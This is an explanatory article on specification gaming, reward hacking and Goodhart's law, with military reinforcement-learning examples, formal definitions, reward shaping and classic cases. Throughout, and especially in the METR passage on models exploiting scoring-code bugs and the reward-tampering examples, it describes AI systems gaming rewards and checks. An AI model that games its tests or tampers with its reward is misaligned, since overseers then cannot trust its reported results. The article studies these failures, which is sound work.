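# Specification Gaming and Goodhart's Law in Military-Style Reinforcement Learning

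## How a reward stands in for a goal

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task while defeating its purpose. Researchers use the term mostly for machine learning, where engineers state the objective as a number and a training process searches for behaviour that makes the number large. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, describes the same problem more broadly. It holds that a statistic that was a good guide to something tends to become a worse one when people start to use it as a target. Both ideas apply to programs that learn to fight in a simulator. Their training usually rewards something easy to record, such as hits, whereas the commander wants something harder to record, such as a convoy's safe arrival in port. Most documented cases of specification gaming come from video games and simulated robots. There are fewer military cases, and the best-known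 military example, a drone that attacks its own operator, never took place.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. This cycle often repeats thousands of times in a single practice run. Nobody shows the agent a correct answer. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely, but leaves the agent some freedom to try others, since an agent that only repeats what has worked may never find anything better. The resulting rule, called a policy, is usually a neural network and gives the probability of each action in each state.

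DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between computer-flown F-16 fighters in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's entry. The agent's state included the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and how much damage each had taken. Its actions set the throttle and control surfaces fifty times per simulated second. The agent came second in the tournament and won all five of its fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

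An action can pay off long after the agent takes it, so training does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises a sum over the whole run:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Pope and colleagues set it at 0.99, a discount of one per cent per step, and added a bonus for varying the choice of actions, which helps the agent explore. A fight could last 300 seconds, but the policies that flew the aircraft took fifty steps a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent.

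The designers' wishes affect the agent only to the extent that someone has turned them into rewards. The true goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the true goal. Outside games with a fixed scoreboard, a reward is nearly always a proxy.

### Why missions are hard to score

Military-style reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually in simulation, by scoring it on winning a fight or completing a mission. The obvious reward is 1 for victory and 0 for everything else. This matches the goal about as closely as a reward can, but it is nearly useless for learning because victory is rare and comes late. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, even the reward for damaging the opponent was too rare. An aircraft did damage only while its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending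 from the attacker's nose. An untrained agent moving the controls at random hardly ever meets these conditions, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

The usual way around this is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster. Pope and colleagues rewarded their agent for pointing its nose at the opponent from behind, closing the distance from behind, and reaching a firing position. They subtracted points when the opponent reached a firing position, and when the agent flew too low or followed too closely. A reward for closing in can teach an aircraft to fly straight past its target, so the team scaled that reward by distance and added the penalty for following too closely.

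The agent's behaviour closely followed these choices. The agent consisted of three separately trained flying policies and a fourth that switched between them. For two of the three, the team replaced the reward for good position with a simpler one that depended only on where the agent's own nose was pointing, and those two learned to attack from any side, including head-on. Experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the fights, and the team kept revising the rewards until the flying looked right. Part of what the designers wanted was therefore left to the viewers' judgement rather than written into the reward. A theorem identifies one family of extra rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged, but extra rewards in general may change it.

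Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, that designers have to write down an objective that is only "a simplified proxy of what they really want", and that a good proxy is harder to find for more complex tasks. One is easy to find for sorting images, since counting errors on labelled pictures comes close to measuring what anyone would want from the system. The reasons they give for why other tasks are harder come close to describing a military mission. Simple equations capture a complicated environment badly, a goal that takes many decisions to reach is difficult to learn, and the system may meet situations that its designer did not foresee.

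Military analysts faced this problem long before anyone trained a neural network to fly. Weiss (1966), in *Systems Analysis Problems of Limited War*, observed that an analyst tuning a simulated weapon system judges progress by measures "only imperfectly related to the military objectives of real operations". Weiss wrote that analysts would like to score a system by its contribution to winning the war, but that even "winning" had been hard to match to outcomes in the limited wars of the preceding two decades. Weiss borrowed the economist Charles Hitch's test that a good criterion at one level agrees with a good criterion at the level above. *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness*, an analysis of defence systems, applies much the same test to a popular measure for comparing weapons, their cost per enemy "kill". This measure seems to work when the parts of a defence do not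 affect one another, but it can mislead when they do.

Weiss's second worry was that checking would be difficult, because data from real combat are sparse and the conditions for collecting them are "hostile and forbidding". A mistake in a weapon's reward may go unnoticed until a war, whereas an engineer would probably find one in a warehouse robot's reward within a week.

### The guns on the merchant ships

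Early in the Second World War, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Some of the ships got anti-aircraft guns for protection, but the guns were expensive and badly needed elsewhere, and crews with little training had hardly any chance of hitting an aircraft. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) reports that people argued for nearly a year over whether to continue arming the ships before somebody decided to analyse the records. Morse and Kimball had both belonged to the US Navy's operations research group, one of the wartime teams of scientists who studied combat data for commanders.

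The guns were there to protect the ship, but analysts first judged them by how often they shot down the attacker. That happened in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which made the guns look like a waste of money. The analysts then compared what happened to ships that fired and ships that did not. *Operations Research in the Atlantic* (2018), an account on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reports that in level bombing attacks, firing back cut the chance of being sunk from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. The blog is a second-hand source, but its figures fit Morse and Kimball's own statement that the guns more than paid for themselves if they reduced the chance of sinking by a factor of more than two. Dive-bombing attacks gave the same result. Pilots under fire aim badly, and a count of aircraft shot down does not measure that effect.

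The same book has a case even closer to the choice between guarding and hunting. In the second half of 1942, British aircraft could escort convoys, hunt German submarines in the Bay of Biscay, or bomb the submarines' bases. Morse and Kimball compared these uses by merchant ships saved per hundred flights. They estimated that a submarine in the North Atlantic sank about 0.8 ships a month and lasted about ten months, so sinking one early saved about eight ships. (A second estimate, based on the time the Germans needed to train a new crew, was about six.) The hunting patrols sank half a submarine per hundred flights and delayed others, saving four to five ships. Bombing the bases saved about one. Escorting every convoy all the time saved about three, and escorting only those under threat of attack saved about 30.

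The analysts could not have ranked these tactics the same way by counting submarines sunk. The raids on the bases would have scored zero, since they sank none in port, although the damage to repair yards kept submarines off the sea and saved about 12 ships in all. The comparison also doesn't support a simple rule of staying close to the convoy, because hunting did better than routine escort but much worse than being present when an attack was coming.

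### An invented escort drone

This example and its numbers are invented. A navy trains a drone in simulation to escort a convoy through waters where enemy aircraft attack. The true goal is for the convoy to arrive. That can happen only once, at the end of a long run, so the designers reward something that happens sooner and more often, giving the drone 10 points for each enemy aircraft it shoots down. The choice seems sensible because an aircraft that has been shot down can no longer bomb the ships. Suppose training finds two policies. Under the first, the drone stays close to the ships and drives attackers off. Under the second, it chases enemy aircraft wherever they go and leaves the ships unprotected while it is away.

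| Policy | Average kills | Average reward | Convoy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close | 1.2 | 12 points | 95% of runs |
| Chase | 3 | 30 points | 60% of runs |

Training leads to chasing because it scores 30 rather than 12, and the last column does not affect the result. Without any malfunction, the training process has found the better policy by the only standard it had, but the share of lost convoys rises from 5 per cent to 40 per cent. This is a very simple form of specification gaming. The narrower term reward hacking refers to gaming by an agent trained on a reward. It also has a formal definition, which compares how two reward functions rank policies.

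An obvious fix is to reward arrival as well. If arrival earns a bonus of B points, staying close is worth 12 + 0.95B on average and chasing is worth 30 + 0.60B, so staying close wins once B exceeds 18 ÷ 0.35, or about 51 points. The designers can calculate this only because the table lists both policies and their arrival rates. In real training, they would have to set the bonus before knowing what the agent would discover. Discounting also increases the bonus required. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus that comes 500 steps after the shooting keeps less than 1 per cent of its value, so it would have to be nearly 8,000 points for staying close to win.

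The drone and the merchant-ship guns were both judged by the same bad measure, enemy aircraft shot down. Counting kills did not change how the gunners fought. It made effective guns look ineffective, and a better measure corrected the mistake. When the kill count is a reward, however, training shapes the drone's behaviour around it. The resulting drone scores higher but is a worse escort than one the designers might have trained in the same simulator.

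### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this difference between observing a measure and trying to control it in the 1970s. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, where the authorities hoped to manage the economy using statistical relationships between money and other quantities. He warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the sentence and remarks that later writers have applied it so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous. Goodhart's original claim is fairly narrow and concerns what happens to a pattern in past data when a government tries to use it for control.

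Most people know a different version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." This wording is usually attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace it to Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation of Goodhart's remark, which Strathern popularized in 1997. The popular version doesn't mention statistics or a central bank, so it applies to anything people can count.

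Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is closely related to Goodhart's law and, in Manheim and Garrabrant's view, arguably older. Campbell wrote about numbers that guide social decisions, such as test scores in schools. He argued that the more people rely on such a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The second claim goes further than Goodhart's sentence. A school that teaches to the test may end up with both less meaningful scores and worse teaching.

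Goodhart's wording fits the convoy well. Suppose the navy had records of earlier escorts in which every drone stayed close to the ships, and the drones with more kills also brought more convoys home. The regularity would be real, and rewarding kills would look like a sound way to use it. But the reward gives drones a reason to leave the ships, which none in the records had done, and from then on more kills go with fewer arrivals. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term Goodhart effect for cases like this, in which optimising a proxy breaks its statistical link to the goal, and they distinguish four ways the link can break.

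## What counts as specification gaming

The escort drone that leaves its convoy is an easy case because we know in advance what the navy wants. Real cases seldom come with a statement of what was intended, so the people who collect them have had to decide which ones count. *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

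"Specification" here includes the training environment and any extra rewards as well as the main one. A flaw in a simulator's physics once let a simulated walking robot hook its legs together and slide along the ground. That counts as gaming because the designers had tacitly assumed the physics was sound, and the robot's high score depended on that assumption being false.

Taken literally, the definition might be too broad, since an agent that is merely bad at its task also collects some reward without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna's public list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, started in 2018, is therefore meant for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Krakovna admitted that the category is somewhat vague, but one rough test is whether the agent already scores well. An arm that keeps dropping the block scores badly and should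 improve with more training, whereas an arm that flips the block already scores well, so more training will only make it flip the block more reliably.

Papers differ on whether "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" mean the same thing. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat them as synonyms in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. They separate cases where the reward is flawed, which call for a new reward, from cases where the environment has an exploitable flaw, which call for a repaired simulator, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit during training and "specification gaming" for what it does once in use.

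### Neighbouring failures

Several other failures look like specification gaming from the outside. The bug and failure-to-learn examples are invented, and the tampering example is hypothetical.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The agent earns a high reward and defeats its purpose | The arm flips the block instead of stacking it |
| Reward tampering | The agent changes the process that computes or delivers the reward | An agent installs its own software update, which fixes its reward at the maximum |
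| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward is correct, but the agent has learned a wrong goal that fitted the training conditions | An agent goes on following a guide who now leads it astray |
| Ordinary software bug | A fault in the code spoils the behaviour and earns the agent nothing | A reversed signal turns a drone left when its policy chose right |
| Failure to learn | The agent never becomes good at the task | A dogfighting agent rewarded only for hits never scores one and still flies at random |

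*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the example of an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from run to run. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, steering skilfully round obstacles but losing points, even though it could observe its losses. The reward had been correct throughout. In a separate test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues do not count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was no longer competent or pursuing any particular goal.

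A useful check is to look at the reward while the agent is misbehaving. The block-flipping arm was earning a high reward, whereas the misled follower was accumulating a negative one. The check fails when both faults occur at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers may reward the wrong thing and the agent may also generalise badly from what they rewarded.

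Researchers disagree most about how to classify tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from gaming. In their account, an agent tampers when it breaks a condition its designers rely on, such as that it will not edit the code that computes its reward. It can do this by altering the reward function or corrupting the function's inputs. Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, list tampering among the problems to overcome in solving specification gaming, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The label matters less than the remedy, since improving the reward formula does not fix every case. If a drone learned to blind the camera that records its misses, a better formula for scoring misses would not help, because it would still depend on that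 camera's data.

### A test for pairs of rewards

These descriptions apply to behaviour that somebody has already seen. A designer would rather know before training whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition with that question in mind. Write J₁(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

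J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises one score and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The convoy example meets this definition because switching from staying close to chasing raises the kill reward and lowers the chance of arrival. With a bonus of 100 points for arrival, staying close earns 107 and chasing earns 90, so the new reward and the true goal are unhackable on these two policies. If training could also find a third policy that averages six kills and gets 55 per cent of convoys home, that policy would earn 115 and the pair would be hackable again. Whether a reward is hackable therefore depends on which policies are available.

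Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward of one point each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one. If only the attic earns a point, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also make a reward hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of one point for each is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn two points to the kitchen's one but are worth only 2.5.

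### Why almost every proxy fails

The cleaning robot's first proxy passes only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act at random, the proxy fails because it can rank a worse robot above a better one. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so nine times in ten, earns an average of 0.9 points under the proxy and is worth 0.9 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns no points but is worth 1 to the owner.

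Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It covers stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability, and excludes trivial rewards, which give every policy the same score. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks them in exactly the same order as the true reward.

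The proof rests on the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and let R(s, a) be the reward for doing so. Then

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy can thus be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with equal scores lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets for different scores are parallel, like the pages of a closed book. A second reward produces a second stack of sheets through the same points. If the two stacks tilt differently, a small step in some direction raises the first score and lowers the second, which makes the rewards hackable. If they tilt the same way, the two scores either rise together everywhere or move in opposite directions everywhere. Only the first of these is unhackable, and then the rankings are identical.

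The argument relies on small changes to a policy in any direction, so the theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an "open" region, meaning one in which every action probability can move slightly up or down. The theorem still applies under some natural restrictions, such as considering only policies whose score is close to the best possible or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because these sets still contain open regions.

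Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic policies in this setting, does help. For any such list and any true reward, Skalse and colleagues showed that some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. It can score two policies equally where the true reward separates them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original statement. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, so if the only choice is between staying close and chasing, a reward must either rank them as the true goal does, reverse that ranking, or score them equally.

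The theorem is discouraging for designers because combat agents are usually neural networks that output probabilities, so training searches the kind of policy set in which imperfect proxies are hackable. However, the proof doesn't cover a flight simulator's continuous states, and it shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse or how much would be lost. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about some elaborate behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true one, which training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

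*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result from rewards to simulators, which matters for agents that train almost entirely in simulation. With the same reward in both, some policy will score higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality, unless the simulator and reality rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The paper also bounds how large these reversals can be. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, as in Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, and rewards of at most one point per step, no policy can total more than 100 points. If the simulator's probabilities are never off by more than 0.0001, one policy cannot beat another by more than about one point in simulation and also lose to it by more than about one point in reality. At an error of 0.01, this simple version of the bound does not rule out any reversal.

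### Worse than a reference policy

If nearly every proxy fails a definition, that definition cannot separate bad proxies from tolerable ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy. Designers picture a normal range of behaviour and pick a quantity that tracks the goal within it. The definition represents this range with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

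Their traffic simulator has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. When trained on speed alone, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the main road flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true score, where closer to zero is better, fell from −2,280 under the base policy, which represents normal driving, to −57,380. When the team added a penalty for entering situations that the base policy rarely reaches, the best version scored −1,150, better than the base policy.

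The correlation requirement excludes some failures that would otherwise look like hacking. If a programmer reverses the sign of the true reward by mistake, training will produce terrible behaviour, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking because there was no reasonable proxy. The base policy also sets a threshold for hacking. A chatbot that drifts into nonsense while its score climbs has hacked its reward, whereas one that gives mediocre but sensible answers may just not be very good.

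The drawback is that the result depends on which base policy is chosen. The chasing drone is a hack compared with drones that stay close and bring 95 per cent of convoys home. But if the navy's existing drones bring home only 50 per cent, chasing is an improvement at 60 per cent and no longer counts as a hack, even though a much better policy was available. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the rewards are hackable in both cases.

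The two approaches are nearly the same when the set of policies is very small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps Skalse and colleagues' definition, which it calls canonical and particularly strict, but in one proof applies it to only two policies, the optimised one and a reference. The definition then depends on whether optimisation has raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward relative to the reference, which is close to what Laidlaw and colleagues ask.

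### Hard cases

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, recalled that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move proved pivotal in AlphaGo's win.

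Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". This is true of the behaviour alone, since both solutions scored well and neither was expected. But AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go, which was also what its designers wanted. Because the proxy and the goal were the same, no change of policy could raise one and lower the other, so move 37 is not gaming under either formal definition. Surprise is a reason to examine a case more closely, but neither definition requires it.

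A strategy that the written rules allow and the organisers later ban is harder to classify, because two parties may have had different goals. The fleets that won a war-game tournament for the program Eurisko are an example. They satisfied an entrant who wanted to win under the published rules, but not an organiser who wanted the tournament to reward plausible fleets. A ban is some evidence of what the organisers originally wanted, though they might equally ban a legitimate strategy because it makes games dull. Poker, by contrast, needed no rule change after the program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, partly by betting sums like $10,000 into pots of about $100. Experts had associated such bets with bad players, but professionals adopted the technique. Krakovna and colleagues allow for both points of view. A researcher testing a learning algorithm can see a loophole as a sign that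 the algorithm works, while someone who needs the task done sees it as a failure.

Sometimes nobody has decided what the true reward is. Both formal definitions take it as given, so they cannot be applied directly, but they can still be tried with goals the designer might have had. Suppose the navy values both convoy arrivals and enemy losses, but has never decided how many enemy aircraft a convoy's arrival is worth. On the invented figures, staying close is better if the number is above about five, and chasing is better if it is lower. A navy that places the number somewhere between 20 and 50 can call the chasing drone a case of gaming without being more exact. A range of two to ten does not settle the question, because it includes numbers on both sides of five. In that case the navy's real problem is that it deployed the drone before deciding what the escort was for.

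### The objection from intent

All these definitions refer to what somebody wanted, so a critic may say that specification gaming is a matter of opinion. This complaint matters in practice because if researchers define gaming differently, their counts of it can't be compared. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments on dangerous AI behaviour, criticises a 2025 study of specification gaming in reasoning models for, among other things, defining the property imprecisely. The review rates the overall evidence for reward hacking as only "weakly plausible".

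The usual reply is that a concept can depend on a person's goal without being arbitrary. Once the navy has said that it wants convoys to arrive, even observers with opposed politics can settle whether chasing defeats that purpose by comparing arrival rates. In many cases the intent is also obvious to everyone involved. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The same models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. It is hard to argue that the intent was only an observer's interpretation when the models that ignored it could also state it. This evidence covers only models that use language, because a flight-control network cannot answer questions about what its designers wanted.

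The objection is strongest when designers describe their goal only after seeing the result, because they can then call any welcome surprise ingenious and any unwelcome one a hack. Stating the goal and a reference policy before training removes much of that freedom, but this may be difficult for military tasks. If an armed force cannot define winning, the problem Weiss saw in limited wars, it will also have trouble judging whether its agent has gamed its specification.

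## The classic cases and what they share

Much of the evidence for specification gaming comes from Krakovna's catalogue, which began in April 2018 with 30 cases taken from other people's lists. Krakovna and colleagues counted about 60 in 2020, and Krakovna later cited more than 70 in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it is a hack or merely a surprising solution.

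*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet, gives each case a short description, its original source and the name of whoever passed it on. The sources vary in quality. Many are conference papers, but one is a tweet by the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, who rewarded it for speed and penalised it when its bumpers hit something. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. A few entries may not belong. In one, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* makes a key reappear, which, according to the entry's description, may be an intended feature of the game.

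At least a dozen entries come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes about programs that imitate natural selection. Such a program makes many slightly altered copies of a design, scores them with a "fitness function" and breeds from the best. Although this method differs from reinforcement learning, the fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward and can go wrong in the same ways. The organisers used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 and kept 32. The researchers who did the original work supplied the accounts and became co-authors. One of them was Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures from 1994 account for several of the best-known cases.

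### Going round in circles

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the score, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

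A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race. Suppose a lap of the lagoon takes 50 steps and earns 3 points, while finishing the course takes 1,000 steps, earns 100 points and ends the run. After 1,000 steps, a circling boat has completed 20 laps and earned only 60 points. But its run continues, and after 34 laps it has 102 points. Without discounting or a time limit, circling will eventually outscore finishing as long as each lap earns something, however large the reward for finishing.

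Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With a discount factor γ, circling for ever is worth

3(γ⁵⁰ + γ¹⁰⁰ + γ¹⁵⁰ + …) = 3γ⁵⁰ ÷ (1 − γ⁵⁰),

and finishing is worth 100γ¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Discount factor | Value of circling | Value of finishing | Prize at which finishing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.004 | about 106,000 points |
| 0.999 | 58 | 37 | about 159 points |
| 0.9999 | 598 | 90 | about 661 points |

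No discount factor makes a 100-point prize large enough. The prize needed is lowest, at 159 points, when the discount factor is about 0.999. At 0.99, the finish is so far away that the prize counts for almost nothing. At 0.9999, the prize counts almost in full, but many more laps count too.

The same thing happened in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent was supposed to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

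The bicycle gets closer to the goal on half of each lap and loses the same ground on the other half, but the reward counted only the first half. A circle with a radius of 20 metres therefore earned credit for about 40 metres of progress per lap, with no net progress. Per metre ridden, that is about a third (1/π) of the reward for riding straight at the goal, but the straight ride stops earning reward on arrival. Ignoring discounting and any reward for arriving, circling earns more in total once the bicycle has ridden a little over three times the distance to the goal. Circling may also have been easier to keep up, since Krakovna's spreadsheet lists the loop as "physically stable". The spreadsheet places the circle around the goal, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm place it around the start, which is a good reason to check its entries against the original papers.

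### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add. Klassen introduces the idea with a bicycle on a short row of positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn a total of 3 − 2 = 1 point. The agent can therefore always score more by going back and forth once more before finishing, so it does best by never finishing.

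The designer can fix this by making a step back lose as many points as a step forward gains. Each position gets a number, called its potential, which here is 0, 3, 6 and 9 as the goal gets closer. The bonus for a step is the change in potential, so a step back now loses 3 points. Going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added any bonuses. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape and the bonus to a change in height. Any route that returns to its starting point has no net change in height, and so gives no net bonus.

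In general, write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. Ng and colleagues proved that adding

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′ does not change which policies are best. When there is no discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses around a loop from A to B to C and back to A are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With discounting, later bonuses count for less, so the bonuses may not cancel exactly at the moment the loop closes. But over the first n steps of any run, everything except the two ends still cancels, and the discounted bonuses add up to

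γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. The other term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the run began, which no policy can affect. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. That is the strict condition Skalse and colleagues later found for a proxy to be unhackable, so a reward with bonuses of this form is unhackable relative to the reward without them. (If a run can end early, the designer must set the potential of every ending to zero. Otherwise the agent can earn a bonus by ending the run in one place rather than another.)

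The theorem also shows that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy come out best in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs a separate reason to think it is safe in the environment being used. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that did not have the right form.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat in the same way and describe its targets as a shaping reward. In OpenAI's account, however, the targets were how the game itself gave points, with no underlying reward for finishing, so there was nothing for the theorem to preserve. To keep the targets as a harmless guide, a designer would first have to add a reward for finishing. The potential could then be the number of targets currently knocked down, so the boat would have to lose points each time one reappeared.

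Even a safe bonus can make learning very slow if Φ is poorly chosen. Wiewiora showed that, for a common family of learning methods, adding these bonuses is equivalent to using Φ as the agent's first guess at how much reward each state will lead to. The ideal potential would be the most reward the agent can get from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train the agent. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, points out that most successful robotics work has used simpler bonuses that are not guaranteed to be safe.

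### Flaws in the simulated world

Sims wanted to evolve creatures made of connected blocks that could move across the ground. Their fitness was their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They became tall and rigid and fell over, rather than evolving limbs or a snake-like crawl, and some added a somersault to travel further. Falling is consistent with the laws of physics, but Sims had overlooked that a tall creature starts the test with potential energy from its height. The solution, Lehman and colleagues report, was to let this energy run out before measuring the creatures' speed.

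Other creatures depended on errors in the simulator. The simulator calculated movement in small time steps, with a method accurate enough for ordinary motion but not for fast motion. Some swimming creatures twitched small parts of their bodies, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air.

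Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers could not move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned points for using the boxes or ramps.

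After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After 75 million more, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them in place. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last development, but by 380 million games the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent could move a box while standing on it by holding on to it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

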